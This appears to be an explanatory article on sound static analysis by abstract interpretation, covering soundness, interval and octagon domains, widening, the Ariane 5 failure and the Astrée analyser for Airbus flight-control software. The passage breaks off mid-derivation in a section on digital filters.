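# Property-specific static analysis of large industrial codebases

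## Checking a program for one property without running it

Static analysis works out what a program can do from its code, without running it. Most static analysers look for particular kinds of fault, such as a division by zero or a read from memory outside an array. *Verification of Control System Software*, by Monniaux and Miné, describes a tool that proved the flight-control code of the Airbus A380 free of a whole class of such faults. Facebook's engineers routinely run other analysers on millions of lines of code, according to *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021). Neither use requires a complete written account of what the software is for. Neural networks pose a related but harder problem. Nobody can yet fully explain what a large network computes, but static analysis is a possible model for answering one pressing question about a network while leaving the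 rest open.

A codebase is all the source code behind a program or a family of programs. Cousot (2007) reports that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had 130,000 lines of code in its first version and 250,000 in its second, while that of the A380 had a million. Commercial codebases can be much larger. Bessey, Block and colleagues write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010) that the makers of the analyser Coverity had to be ready for 20 or 30 million lines when they tried it on a prospective customer's code. Someone who read one line a second, day and night, would need more than seven months to read 20 million lines.

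Engineers usually look for faults by testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen. Good test suites run every instruction at least once. But as Monniaux and Miné point out, no test suite can exercise every possible execution on every possible input, and an instruction that works a thousand times may fail the next time because a variable holds a different value. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible pairs of inputs. Trying them all at a billion runs a second would take about 585 years.

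A static analyser gets round this by working with sets of values instead of single ones. Here is a fragment in the programming language C:

```c
int a[10] = {0};            /* ten cells, numbered 0 to 9        */
int i = read_dial();        /* a whole number from 0 to 10       */
int d = (i < 5) ? -1 : 1;   /* -1 if i is below 5, otherwise 1   */
int x = a[i];               /* fetch cell number i               */
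int y = x / d;              /* divide it by d                    */
```

A property is a true-or-false statement about all the program's possible runs. "No run reads outside the array" is false here, because with the dial at 10 the fourth line reads a cell that does not exist. "No run divides by zero" is true, because `d` is always −1 or 1. Each property rules out a kind of run-time error, an operation whose result the language leaves undefined or treats as fatal. A C program that reads past the end of an array may crash or continue with whatever is next in memory. A tester who tries the dial at 3 and at 7 executes every line and both branches of the third line but does not find the out-of-bounds read.

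One simple analyser records only the smallest and largest value each variable can have. It computes that `i` lies between 0 and 10, compares this with the cell numbers 0 to 9, and correctly prints an alarm at the fourth line. An alarm is a report that a violation may occur at a given point in the code. For `d` the analyser records the range from −1 to 1, which includes zero, so it prints another alarm at the last line. This is a false alarm, because no real run can produce the violation. A different analyser might have no information about `read_dial` and might be designed to print nothing about an array access when the range of the index is unknown. It would then fail to report the real violation at the fourth line, which is called a missed bug.

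### Why no tool is exact

An analyser could easily avoid the false alarm in the example by storing the values −1 and 1 separately instead of the range between them. One might hope that enough such improvements would produce a tool that is right about every program.

H. G. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a limit on checking properties of what programs compute. In programmers' terms, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has, which remain easy to answer.

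Division by zero shows why this is difficult. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program can divide by zero. If a line that divides by zero is added to the end of any program P that contains no divisions, the new program divides by zero exactly when P reaches its end. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any such P finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve it. If one existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction was that it would finish and stopping otherwise.

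Two qualifications matter in practice. First, real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle follow a program through all its states, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> of them. Second, Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* makes the same point about termination. Under the theorem, no tool can be right about all programs, but a tool can still be right about very many.

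As Henglein explains in *Technical Perspective*, no automatic tool can always give an exact answer about whether a program in a general-purpose language has a property that some programs have and others lack. The tool's designers can restrict which programs it accepts. Many compilers do this with types, which are labels such as "whole number" or "text" that limit what a program may do with a value. Programmers must then write code that the tool can check. If the tool has to accept any program, its designers must decide what it does in the cases it cannot settle. Reporting an alarm every time leads to false alarms, while reporting nothing leads to missed bugs.

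The two families of tools differ in how they handle doubtful cases. Under stated assumptions, a sound analyser never misses a violation of its property. It prints an alarm in every doubtful case, so if a sound analyser for division by zero prints no alarms, this proves under those assumptions that no run of the program divides by zero. A bug-finder may miss violations, and its users judge it by the faults it reports. If it reports none, that doesn't prove the program is free of violations, although a good bug-finder's empty report makes some faults less likely.

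An analysis is always sound or unsound with respect to a particular property. Meyer illustrates this with dead code, which no run can reach. If a style checker wrongly warns that reachable code is dead, the warning is only a false alarm. If a compiler that deletes dead code to make programs smaller makes the same mistake, it is unsound, because it removes code the program needs.

Soundness alone is also easy to achieve, since a tool that prints an alarm at every line never misses anything. Combining soundness with precision, the share of alarms that are real, is harder. In the five-line example, the simple analyser has a precision of one half. Henglein imagines a tool that prints 1,000 warnings of which 10 are genuine, and doubts that anyone could use it. Proof requires even higher precision, because somebody has to deal with every alarm before the proof is complete. Blanchet, Cousot and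 colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, estimated that a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual work.

Developers of a bug-finder can easily reduce false alarms by dropping the checks that cause most of them and accepting more missed bugs. Bessey and colleagues did this freely, sometimes skipping whole files. Developers of a sound analyser can't do this, so they have to make the analysis itself more precise.

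### Where the rule comes from

Every check compares a program with a rule, and some of these rules come from the programming language. C, for example, does not define what happens when a program divides by zero, reads outside an array, or produces an arithmetic overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it. Blanchet and colleagues chose to check rules of this kind because a tool can extract them automatically from the source code, without anyone having to write a formal specification.

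Other rules come from an interface, the set of operations that one part of a program offers to the others. A lock, for instance, keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Code that acquires a lock must release it, or other parts may wait forever. Bessey and colleagues describe a checker that finds the calls to `lock()` and `unlock()` and follows the paths through the code between them, looking for a path that never unlocks after locking, or that locks twice.

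A policy is a rule that an organisation sets for its software, most often for security. *Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, introduces its subject to students with questions such as "Can non-trusted users affect sensitive information?" A familiar case is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the program passes them to the database. The corresponding check traces data from where outsiders can enter it to the operations where it could do harm.

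The far end of the range is a full specification of what the program is meant to do. For example, a sorting routine must return the same items in the right order, and a flight-control program must keep the aircraft stable. A tool can check such requirements only if somebody has written them down precisely, which nobody has done for most software. Even Airbus had no formal specifications when it evaluated analysis tools for its flight software, according to *ASTRÉE*, a talk by Mauborgne, who helped develop the analyser Airbus later used.

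Language rules, interface rules and policies need no such document because each concerns operations that a tool can locate in the code. To check a division, the analyser needs to know the values the divisor can take, but not why the program divides. To check locking, it needs the order of certain calls, and to check a security policy, it needs the route that data takes. People still have to supply some information, such as the names of the locking functions or a list of untrusted inputs, but they supply it once for many programs. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a program does its job well. For example, a flight-control program that only kept every control surface in neutral would pass a check for division by zero.

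Checking even one narrow property can require analysing the whole program. For example, the divisor in one line may depend on a sensor value that the program read 50,000 lines earlier. In the control programs that Blanchet and colleagues studied, the analyser did not need to know the program's purpose, but it had to account for the values of all the variables, and leaving out any part of the program led to false alarms.

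### From lint to Ariane 5

The first widely known checker of this kind for C was lint, developed at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s. Johnson (1978) explained in *Lint, a C Program Checker* that most of its algorithms were "a compromise", because deciding whether a program ever calls its exit function is equivalent to the halting problem. To catch variables that a program reads before setting them, lint checked whether the first use appeared in the file before the first assignment, ignoring execution order. This was quick but flagged some correct programs. Johnson recognized that if too few messages point to real bugs, the messages lose credibility and obscure the important ones.

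A sounder method, abstract interpretation, already existed. Patrick and Radhia Cousot, working in Grenoble, had presented it in 1977 as a theory of how to compute descriptions, such as the ranges in the example above, that cover every possible run. Giacobazzi and Ranzato recount that it spread slowly over the next two decades, partly because it lacked a large industrial success. An accident then created the opportunity for one.

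On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, Europe's new space launcher, veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the conversion of a single number. The rocket measured its orientation and movement with two identical units, one active and one on standby, running software almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a quantity related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The standby unit's processor shut down, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit's did the same a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent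 out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, swinging the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The project's engineers had looked for this kind of error by analyzing every operation that could fail, and had found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the fatal one, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80 percent and partly because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a wide margin. In the terms used above, they dismissed an alarm as false, and on Ariane 4 they were right to do so. Whether the conversion could overflow depended on how the rocket flew, which could not be determined from the code. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

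Miné (2013), in *Static analysis by abstract interpretation*, concludes from the accident that duplicate computers do not help when they run the same software, and that neither a "safe" programming language (here Ada) nor testing is enough. However, nobody had tested the unit under the flight conditions of Ariane 5, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault. The accident therefore shows the effect of a missing test more clearly than the limits of thorough testing. But the board also recommended verifying the range of values of any variable in the flight software, which is almost exactly what a range-based analyser does.

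Alain Deutsch, a French researcher on the team that investigated the bug, ran his own prototype analyser on the Ada code. In 1999 he co-founded PolySpace to turn the analyser into a product. In November 2001 the Cousots began work in Paris on Astrée, a sound analyser for control software. A group of American researchers brought Coverity, an unsound tool, to market in 2002. It tried to find as many errors as possible but did not verify that none remained. Bessey and colleagues recall that unsoundness was controversial among researchers around 2000 but close to the norm for commercial products within a decade.

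Cousot (2008) allowed that unsound analysis may help to find bugs, but still held that safety-critical software needs proof that at least some common kinds are absent. Advocates of proof and advocates of bug-finding had different code in mind. Mauborgne reports that Airbus expected bug-finders to be useless to it, because makers of critical software work under restrictive rules and leave very few bugs, if any. They need assurance instead. The Coverity team ran its tool on large systems that nobody had checked before, and always found bugs. The two groups disagreed more about what a tool should guarantee than about the mathematics it used. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato, Facebook's Infer, a bug-finder from the following decade, is based on abstract interpretation, as Astrée is.

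## How abstract interpretation proves that an error cannot occur

An analyser that records only a smallest and a largest value for each variable can still prove things about programs with infinitely many possible runs. It has to treat every instruction, and above all every loop, so that no possible value ever drops out of its records. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, worked out when that condition holds, for ranges and for many other kinds of description. This small program shows most of the theory at work:

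```c
double x = 0;
while (1) {                      /* repeat forever           */
    double y = 100 / (30 - x);   /* safe unless x equals 30  */
    x = 0.5 * x + 10;
}
```

At the top of the loop, `x` is 0, then 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, always getting closer to 20. It never equals 30, so the division is safe. An analyser has to prove this mechanically, without running the loop forever.

### Reachable states and descriptions of them

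A state of a program consists of the point that execution has reached and the value of every variable there. Some states are initial, and each instruction leads from one state to the next. The reachable states are all those that some run can arrive at from an initial state in any number of steps. Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, in *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, define this set R as the smallest solution of an equation:

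R = I ∪ F(R)

The set R of states that a program can reach is the smallest solution of the equation R = I ∪ F(R), where I is the set of initial states and F(R) is the set of states that one step leads to from a state in R. Such a solution is called a least fixpoint. If R contains no state in which the program is about to divide by zero, then no run divides by zero.

R does not record the order in which states occur, so we cannot tell from R alone whether one reachable state always comes before another. Checking for division by zero does not require that order. However, no general procedure can compute R, because such a procedure could also determine whether any program finishes.

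A proof of safety does not need R itself. It can use any larger set, called an over-approximation, that includes all of R and no bad state. Bertrane and colleagues give the example of an input voltage whose real range is unknown. The analyser can assume that the voltage takes any value the hardware register can hold. If the program is safe for all of those values, it is safe for the real ones.

An abstract domain is the limited vocabulary in which an analyser writes down such sets. In the interval domain each variable gets a pair of bounds, written [a, b]. The concretisation function γ (gamma) gives the meaning of a description, which is the set of all concrete values that fit it:

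γ([a, b]) = {x : a ≤ x ≤ b}

With two variables, γ maps a pair of intervals to a rectangle, and with more variables it maps the intervals to a box. The domain also needs an order, so that the analyser can check whether one description covers another. Finally, it needs a description that allows every possible value of every variable.

Every set of numbers has a tightest interval around it, and an abstraction function α (alpha) returns that interval. For the set {−1, 1}, it returns [−1, 1]. The false alarm about the divisor `d` in the earlier five-line example arose because γ([−1, 1]) contains 0. Some domains, such as polygons, have no α. A disc has no tightest polygon around it, because any polygon that contains the disc can be made tighter by cutting off a corner. Bertrane and colleagues note that a designer can then work with γ alone.

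### An abstract version of each instruction

The analyser executes the program on descriptions instead of values, so every instruction needs an abstract version, which specialists call a transfer function. Miné, in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, lists the rules for interval arithmetic:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
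- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd

If `x` lies in [0, 16], these rules place 0.5x + 10 in [10, 18].

Soundness is a condition on each of these rules. Let F be what an instruction really does to a set of states and F<sup>#</sup> its abstract version. For every description A, the rule must satisfy

F(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(F<sup>#</sup>(A))

When the real instruction runs on any concrete state that fits the abstract state A, the resulting state must fit the result of running the abstract instruction on A. The abstract result may also fit states that never occur.

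The analysis must also account for rounding in computer arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the loop's `x` always stays below 20. In double-precision arithmetic, rounding brings it to exactly 20 after about fifty passes, so an analyser based on exact arithmetic could wrongly conclude that `x` never reaches 20. Blanchet and colleagues therefore round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Conditions and branches need two more operations. When the analyser enters a branch, it discards the values that fail the branch's condition. For example, if `x` lies in [0, 100], then inside `if (x <= 10)` it lies in [0, 10]. Where two branches meet again, the analyser computes their join, a description that covers both. The join of [a, b] and [c, d] is the interval from the smaller of a and c to the larger of b and d. The analyser passes the result of each instruction to the next, so if each step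 covers everything that can happen, the whole chain does too. The analyser's designer can therefore prove soundness once for each kind of instruction, rather than again for each program.

### The loop

A loop is harder, because the analyser cannot tell in advance how many times it will run. At the top of the example loop, `x` is either the initial 0 or the result of an earlier pass. The analyser therefore looks for an interval X that satisfies

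X = [0, 0] ∪ (0.5X + 10)

where ∪ now stands for the join. The obvious method is to start from [0, 0] and keep recomputing the right-hand side. This gives [0, 10], [0, 15], [0, 17.5], [0, 18.75] and so on. In exact arithmetic the sequence never ends, and even with rounding a loop can take an enormous number of passes to settle.

The Cousots solve this with widening, which deliberately overestimates the interval. The analyser compares the old interval with the new one, keeps any unchanged bound, and replaces any bound that has moved outwards with −∞ or +∞. Here the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound rises from 0 to 10, so the result is [0, +∞]. Another pass gives [0, 0] ∪ [10, +∞], which is [0, +∞] again, so the analysis stops. The answer is correct, but since [0, +∞] includes 30, the analyser has to print an alarm at the division.

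After widening, a downward phase called narrowing can often recover the lost precision. *An Introduction to Abstract Interpretation (with a Look at Abstract Fixpoint Checking)* (Cousot, 2000) gives the example of a loop that starts `x` at 1 and adds 1 while `x < 10000`. Plain iteration would need thousands of passes. Widening reaches [1, +∞] almost at once, and the analyser then iterates again without widening. The loop's condition cuts the range inside the loop to [1, 9999], and `x` must be exactly 10,000 on exit. Narrowing does not help in the example with 0.5x + 10, which has no condition to cut the range, because applying 0.5x + 10 to an infinite upper bound gives infinity again.

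Blanchet and colleagues use a gentler widening. When an upper bound rises, it moves up to the next number on a fixed list of thresholds, and goes to infinity only when the list runs out. With the powers of two as thresholds, the example goes as follows:

| Interval before the pass | Result of the pass, joined with the initial 0 | Interval after widening |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | [0, 10] | [0, 16] |
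| [0, 16] | [0, 18] | [0, 32] |
| [0, 32] | [0, 26] | [0, 32], stable |

In the last row, the result lies inside the interval the pass started from, so the analyser can stop. The interval [0, 32] is an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop.

One stable pass proves the bound for every number of passes, by ordinary mathematical induction. Before the first pass `x` is 0, which lies in [0, 32]. If `x` lies in [0, 32] before some pass, then after it `x` lies in [10, 26], which is inside [0, 32]. There can be no first pass on which `x` escapes, and so it never escapes. Cousot (2000), in *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking*, states the general rule. A set A proves a program safe if it meets three conditions:

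- I ⊆ A, so A contains every initial state
- F(A) ⊆ A, so no single step leads out of A
- A contains no bad state

These conditions do not depend on how A was found. Widening is in effect a way of guessing, and a poor guess makes the result less precise, but the final check would reject an interval that was too small. This is also why an analyser can handle a program that never stops, such as a controller that repeats its main loop for as long as the machine is on.

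The bound 32 is still too weak to prove the division safe, because [0, 32] contains 30. The analyser therefore makes one more pass, without widening. Every value at the top of the loop is either the initial 0 or the result of running the body on a value in [0, 32], so every value lies in [0, 26]. The divisor 30 − x then lies in [4, 30], which excludes zero, so the division is safe. Further passes would give [0, 23], [0, 21.5] and so on, with the upper bound approaching 20. The analyser may stop after any of them, because each interval is a proved bound.

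The thresholds do not have to be chosen precisely. For an assignment of the form x = αx + β with 0 ≤ α < 1, Blanchet and colleagues show that the magnitude of `x` never exceeds M if M is at least as large as both the magnitude of the starting value and |β| / (1 − α). In the example, the smallest such M is 10 / 0.5, or 20, so any list that contains a number of at least 20 leads to a finite bound. With a coarse list of 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the analysis would stop at [0, 1000], and seven further passes would bring the upper bound below 30.

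### Where precision goes

Interval arithmetic, like widening, can introduce imprecision, because it treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. Suppose `x` lies in [0, 1] and the program computes x − 0.2x. The analyser applies the rules step by step and gets [0, 1] − [0, 0.2], which is [−0.2, 1], but the true range is [0, 0.8]. The lower bound of −0.2 would require the first `x` to be 0 and the second to be 1, which is impossible because they are the same variable.

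In this case, the analyser built by Blanchet and colleagues first rewrites x − 0.2x as 0.8x, with an allowance for rounding. It then applies the interval rules, which give the exact answer up to that allowance. Miné observes more generally that even when each rule is the best possible, a chain of them usually isn't, so two programs that compute the same thing can get very different results from the same analyser.

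Algebra within one expression is no help when the connection runs between two variables in different lines. Miné gives a fragment that computes an absolute value. Suppose that `x` is a whole number between −10 and 20, and that the program goes on to use the result as an index into an array with cells 0 to 20:

```c
y = x;
if (y <= 0) y = -x;
z = table[y];
```

The value of `y` at the last line is always between 0 and 20, but intervals cannot prove this. Inside the branch, the analyser restricts `y` to at most 0 but keeps the range [−10, 20] for `x`, so it computes [−20, 10] for −x. After the join, `y` has the range [−20, 20], and the analyser prints a false alarm about negative indices.

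The missing fact is that `y` equals `x` when the program reaches the test. The property to be proved mentions only `y`, but the proof needs a statement about `y` and `x` together. Bertrane and colleagues compare this with mathematics, where proving a result often means proving a stronger one first. In an even simpler example they give, the signs of two numbers are enough to find the sign of their product, but if one is positive and the other negative, the analyser also needs some idea of their sizes to find the sign of their sum.

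### Octagons

A domain that can express connections between variables is called relational. The most general of the standard ones is the polyhedron domain, which dates from 1978 and allows any linear inequality over any number of variables, such as 3x + 2y − z ≤ 7. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, proposed a cheaper compromise. Octagons allow only constraints of the form

±x ± y ≤ c

with two variables, no coefficients other than plus or minus one, and a constant c. Bounds on a single variable also fit this form. In two dimensions the resulting shape has at most eight sides, hence the name.

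Two such constraints, y − x ≤ 0 and x − y ≤ 0, together mean that `x` and `y` are equal. In the absolute-value fragment, the analyser combines x − y ≤ 0 with the test y ≤ 0 and derives x ≤ 0 inside the branch. So −x lies in [0, 10], the join gives [0, 20] for `y`, and the analyser no longer raises the alarm.

Intervals fail on Miné's own example for a different reason. The program simulates a random walk in which `a` starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each of m steps. It then uses `a` as an index into an array with cells −m to m. Because m is unknown at the time of the analysis, no interval with numerical bounds can express that `a` stays inside the array. The octagon analysis finds that `a` lies between −i + 1 and i − 1 at the start of step i, and from this it derives −m ≤ a ≤ m at the end of the walk.

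Octagons use a well-known method for finding shortest routes. It treats each constraint x − y ≤ c as a road of length c between two towns. Adding x − y ≤ 3 to y − z ≤ 4 gives x − z ≤ 7, just as two roads join into a route, and the tightest constraint between two variables corresponds to the shortest route between two towns. To handle sums, Miné enters every variable twice, once as itself and once with its sign reversed, so that x + y ≤ c becomes a limit on the difference between x and −y. The algorithm tries every town as a stopover between every pair of others, so for n variables its running time grows with n<sup>3</sup>, and the memory for the table of distances grows with n<sup>2</sup>.

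| Domain | What it can express | Cost for n variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | a ≤ x ≤ b | grows in proportion to n |
| Octagons | ±x ± y ≤ c | memory n<sup>2</sup>, time n<sup>3</sup> |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | exponential in practice |

Even n<sup>3</sup> steps are too many for a large program. A single octagon over 10,000 variables would need a table of 400 million entries, and one run of the shortest-route algorithm would take about 8 trillion steps, or more than two hours at a billion steps a second. An analyser has to update its description at almost every instruction. Blanchet and colleagues therefore divide the variables into small groups, called packs, and keep a separate octagon for each. The analysis loses any relation between variables that never share a pack.

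Later work has reduced the computation required. *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) presents a way to add one constraint to an octagon in time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>, down from n<sup>3</sup> in the original method. The usual algorithms also fill in a table entry for every pair of variables, even unrelated ones. *Sparsity Preserving Algorithms for Octagons* (2016) presents algorithms that handle two unrelated groups of variables with the same total computation as handling each group separately.

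Octagons and polyhedra are too imprecise to prove some programs safe. Cousot (2007), in *Avionic Software Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, gives a program that sets `X` to 0 and `Y` to 1 in one branch, does the reverse in the other, and then divides by X − Y. The divisor is always −1 or 1. But every polyhedron that contains two points also contains the line between them, and at the midpoint of this line `X` and `Y` are both 0.5, which makes the divisor 0. The analyser can avoid this false alarm by postponing the join and analysing the division separately for each branch. This technique, called trace partitioning, would also remove the false alarm about `d` in the five-line example. Each postponed join can double the number of cases to analyse, and Blanchet and colleagues use the technique only in a few functions that the user selects.

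Designers usually run several domains together and let them exchange results. If intervals place `x` in [0, 100] and a domain for odd and even numbers shows that `x` is odd, `x` must lie in [1, 99], as Bertrane and colleagues point out. Neither domain could derive this narrower range alone. Combining domains also lets designers add a special-purpose domain for one kind of code, as Astrée's designers did for flight control, without rebuilding the rest of the analyzer.

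### What an alarm means

With the bound [0, 32], the analyser in the first example prints an alarm at the division because its description of `x` includes the value 30, so it cannot complete the proof. In fact, `x` does not equal 30 in any run. Cousot's checking algorithm of 2000 therefore has only two possible answers, "true" and "I don't know". In the 2007 talk, Cousot describes false alarms as unsuccessful automatic proofs. To determine whether the error can occur, a person must look for a run that fails or for a better proof.

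Some alarms show more than that an error is possible. If the analyser computes [0, 0] for a divisor, every run that reaches that line will fail there, although an over-approximation cannot show that any run does reach it. According to Cousot, the analysis of the Ariane 5 software after the 1996 accident classified errors as definite, potential, impossible or unreachable, and found the error that destroyed the rocket. In *Analyzing Program Analyses*, Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato try to prove that an analysis loses no precision on a given program, which gives more reason to trust its alarms. Tools that must show that a bug is real can use under-approximations, which contain only reachable states.

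### Full precision, in principle

Blanchet and colleagues cite a theoretical result that for any finite class of programs, there is an abstract domain that gives full precision with little computation. The example loop illustrates this with a domain that has just two descriptions, "x is between 0 and 26" and "x can be anything". The initial value 0 fits the narrower description. A pass through the loop body gives values between 10 and 23, which also fit it. The analysis therefore finishes after one pass and shows that the division is safe.

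Cousot's 2000 paper makes this a theorem. If an analyser uses the best possible transfer functions and reaches a stable result without widening, it can prove a correct program safe exactly when the analyser's domain contains a suitable invariant, meaning a description that satisfies the three conditions above. Every correct program has such an invariant, because its set of reachable states is one. For a finite list of programs, a designer could in principle put one invariant for each correct program into a single finite domain, and the analyser would then raise no false alarms on any of them.

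This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that works for all programs. Verification is still difficult because somebody has to find the invariants first. According to Cousot, designing the abstraction is as difficult as designing the invariant. The two-description domain works so well only because its inventor had already solved the problem, and it would be useless for almost any other program.

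No finite domain is sufficient for every program in a programming language. Bertrane and colleagues show this with a loop that counts from 0 up to a constant n. Proving the exact range requires the interval [0, n], and since n can be any whole number, no finite domain contains every interval needed. The interval domain has infinitely many elements and handles the loop for every n, but it requires widening and produces false alarms on other programs.

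Blanchet and colleagues therefore targeted an unlimited family of programs similar enough in structure that the same few kinds of invariant recur. This target is broader than a finite list of programs but narrower than a whole language.

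## Astrée and the Airbus flight-control programs

The programs in this family read sensors, compute and move actuators at fixed intervals for as long as the machine is on. Airbus uses such programs in its fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. The analyser that Blanchet and colleagues built for these programs became known as Astrée.

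### One loop and ten thousand variables

A typical program has this outline:

```
set up the variables
repeat for up to 10 hours:
    read the inputs from the sensors
    compute the new state and the outputs
    send the outputs to the actuators
    wait for the next clock tick (every 10 milliseconds)
```

According to Bertrane and colleagues, the Airbus programs typically have about 10,000 global variables, half of them floating-point, and between 100,000 and a million lines of code, mostly in the computing step. A generator produces most of this code from diagrams in which control engineers connect blocks such as delays, sums and filters. It builds the C program by joining copies of short hand-written pieces of code. The result is very regular in its details but hard to follow as a whole, because the generator scatters each computation across the source.

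Two restrictions make the analysis easier. The programs never request extra memory while running, so Astrée knows all the variables in advance. They also contain no recursion, meaning that no function calls itself, directly or through others, so Astrée can analyse each function afresh at every place that calls it, using the values that hold there. This approach is precise but makes the analysed program much larger than the source code.

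The main difficulty is the number of variables, which grows with the length of the program. Most of them keep their values from one tick to the next. At the end of every `if`, the analyser has to join two descriptions of all the variables. The number of tests also grows with the program, so a simple implementation would take four times as long on a program twice the size. But the two branches usually differ in only a few variables. Blanchet and colleagues store the descriptions in trees that share their identical parts, so a join only has to process the parts that differ. This made the analysis of a 10,000-line example seven times faster.

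### Specialists refine, users tune

Blanchet and colleagues divided the work into two stages. In the first, specialists improved the analyser on one program from the family. That program had been in use for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm on it was false. They picked some alarms and traced each one back through the code to where the analyser had lost precision. If the existing domains could express the missing fact, they improved a transfer function or the widening. If not, they designed a new domain. One lost fact often causes many alarms downstream, so a single repair typically removed dozens of alarms and sometimes hundreds.

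In the second stage, users adapt the analyser to other programs of the family by setting parameters. They specify the range of each sensor input and the program's maximum running time. They can also insert directives in the code to apply a computationally intensive domain at a particular point. By 2010, according to Bertrane and colleagues, Astrée had 148 command-line parameters and 32 kinds of directive. Parameters that only affect precision cannot make the proof wrong, but Astrée assumes that the input ranges and running time are correct without checking them.

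### Clocks, packs and Booleans

The designers started with intervals, which produced a large number of false alarms. Many of these came from counters like this one:

```c
if (event) n = n + 1;
```

Suppose a loop adds at most 1 to a 32-bit integer `n` on each pass and runs at most 3.6 million times in ten hours. `n` cannot overflow in that time, because a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. With intervals alone, however, widening pushes the upper bound of `n` to the largest possible integer, and the analyser prints a false alarm for overflow. Astrée's clocked domain adds a hidden variable, `clock`, which goes up by 1 at every tick. For each variable x, the domain records intervals for x, x − clock and x + clock. The difference n − clock starts at 0 and can never rise, because each pass adds 1 to `clock` and at most 1 to `n`. Since `clock` never exceeds 3.6 million, neither does `n`.

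A later domain uses the clock to bound the effect of rounding. A program might divide a number by a constant at the start of each pass and multiply it by the same constant at the end. In exact arithmetic the number would not change, but rounding can make it slightly larger every time. Bertrane and colleagues bound this growth by a factor of (1 + a)<sup>t</sup>, where t is the number of ticks and a is about 10<sup>−7</sup> for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Over ten hours the factor reaches about 1.43, which is too small to cause an overflow.

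Other false alarms came from code that relates several variables, such as this limiter:

```c
R = X - Z;
L = X;
if (R > V) L = Z + V;
```

The code stops `L` from exceeding `Z` by more than `V`. Octagons relate only two variables at a time, so they cannot describe this three-variable constraint exactly. However, Astrée uses the numerical range it already has for `V` to derive fixed bounds on `L − Z`, which are enough to show that later operations on `L` do not overflow. The designers therefore did not need polyhedra, which require far more computation.

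Astrée chooses the packs for its octagons automatically, one for each block of code. A pack contains the variables that occur in the block's linear assignments and tests. On a program of 75,000 lines, this produced 2,600 octagons with four variables each on average. If every pack had exactly four, their tables would hold about 166,000 entries, compared with 400 million for the single octagon. Only 400 of the 2,600 octagons improved the result. Astrée lists the useful ones, so users can run the full analysis overnight and rerun it with only those octagons the next day. This cut one analysis from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes. Reusing the list is safe even after the program has changed, because leaving out an octagon can only cause extra alarms.

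The generated code also stores the results of tests in Boolean variables, which are either true or false, and uses them much later. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives this example, in which `X` is a whole number that cannot be negative:

```c
B = (X == 0);
/* ... other code ... */
if (!B) Y = 1 / X;
```

The division is safe, but intervals cannot prove it because they do not relate `B` to `X`. Astrée uses a decision tree, which keeps one set of intervals for when `B` is true and another for when it is false. When `B` is false, `X` is at least 1. Every additional Boolean can double the number of cases. When Blanchet and colleagues let the packs for these trees grow freely, some contained 36 Booleans, or up to 69 billion cases, and the analysis became very slow. The analysis was still precise enough when they limited each pack to three Booleans, or eight cases.

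### Ellipses for digital filters

Control programs use digital filters to smooth the stream of numbers from a sensor. In a second-order filter, each output depends on the two outputs before it. For example, let X be the latest output, Y the one before it, and t an input between −1 and 1. The next output is

X' = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t

The old X then becomes the new Y. If X and Y start at 0, they stay within modest limits, but interval arithmetic cannot show this. Its bound on the size of X goes from 1 to 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2, and nearly doubles on every further pass. Widening with thresholds does not help, because no finite interval is stable. If X lies in an interval of width w, the term 1.5X alone needs an interval of width 1.5w. The analysis ends with no bound on X, and every calculation that uses X may then cause an alarm too.

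Interval arithmetic fails here because it treats X and Y as independent, so it allows for a large positive X together with a large negative Y. The real filter rarely swings like that from one tick to the next. Blanchet and colleagues found that the following quantity describes its behaviour much better:

q = X<sup>2</sup> − 1.5XY + 0.7Y<sup>2</sup>

The points with q below a given limit fill an ellipse. Suppose for a moment that the input t is 0. If we put the new pair (X', X) into the formula in place of (X, Y) and multiply out, we get

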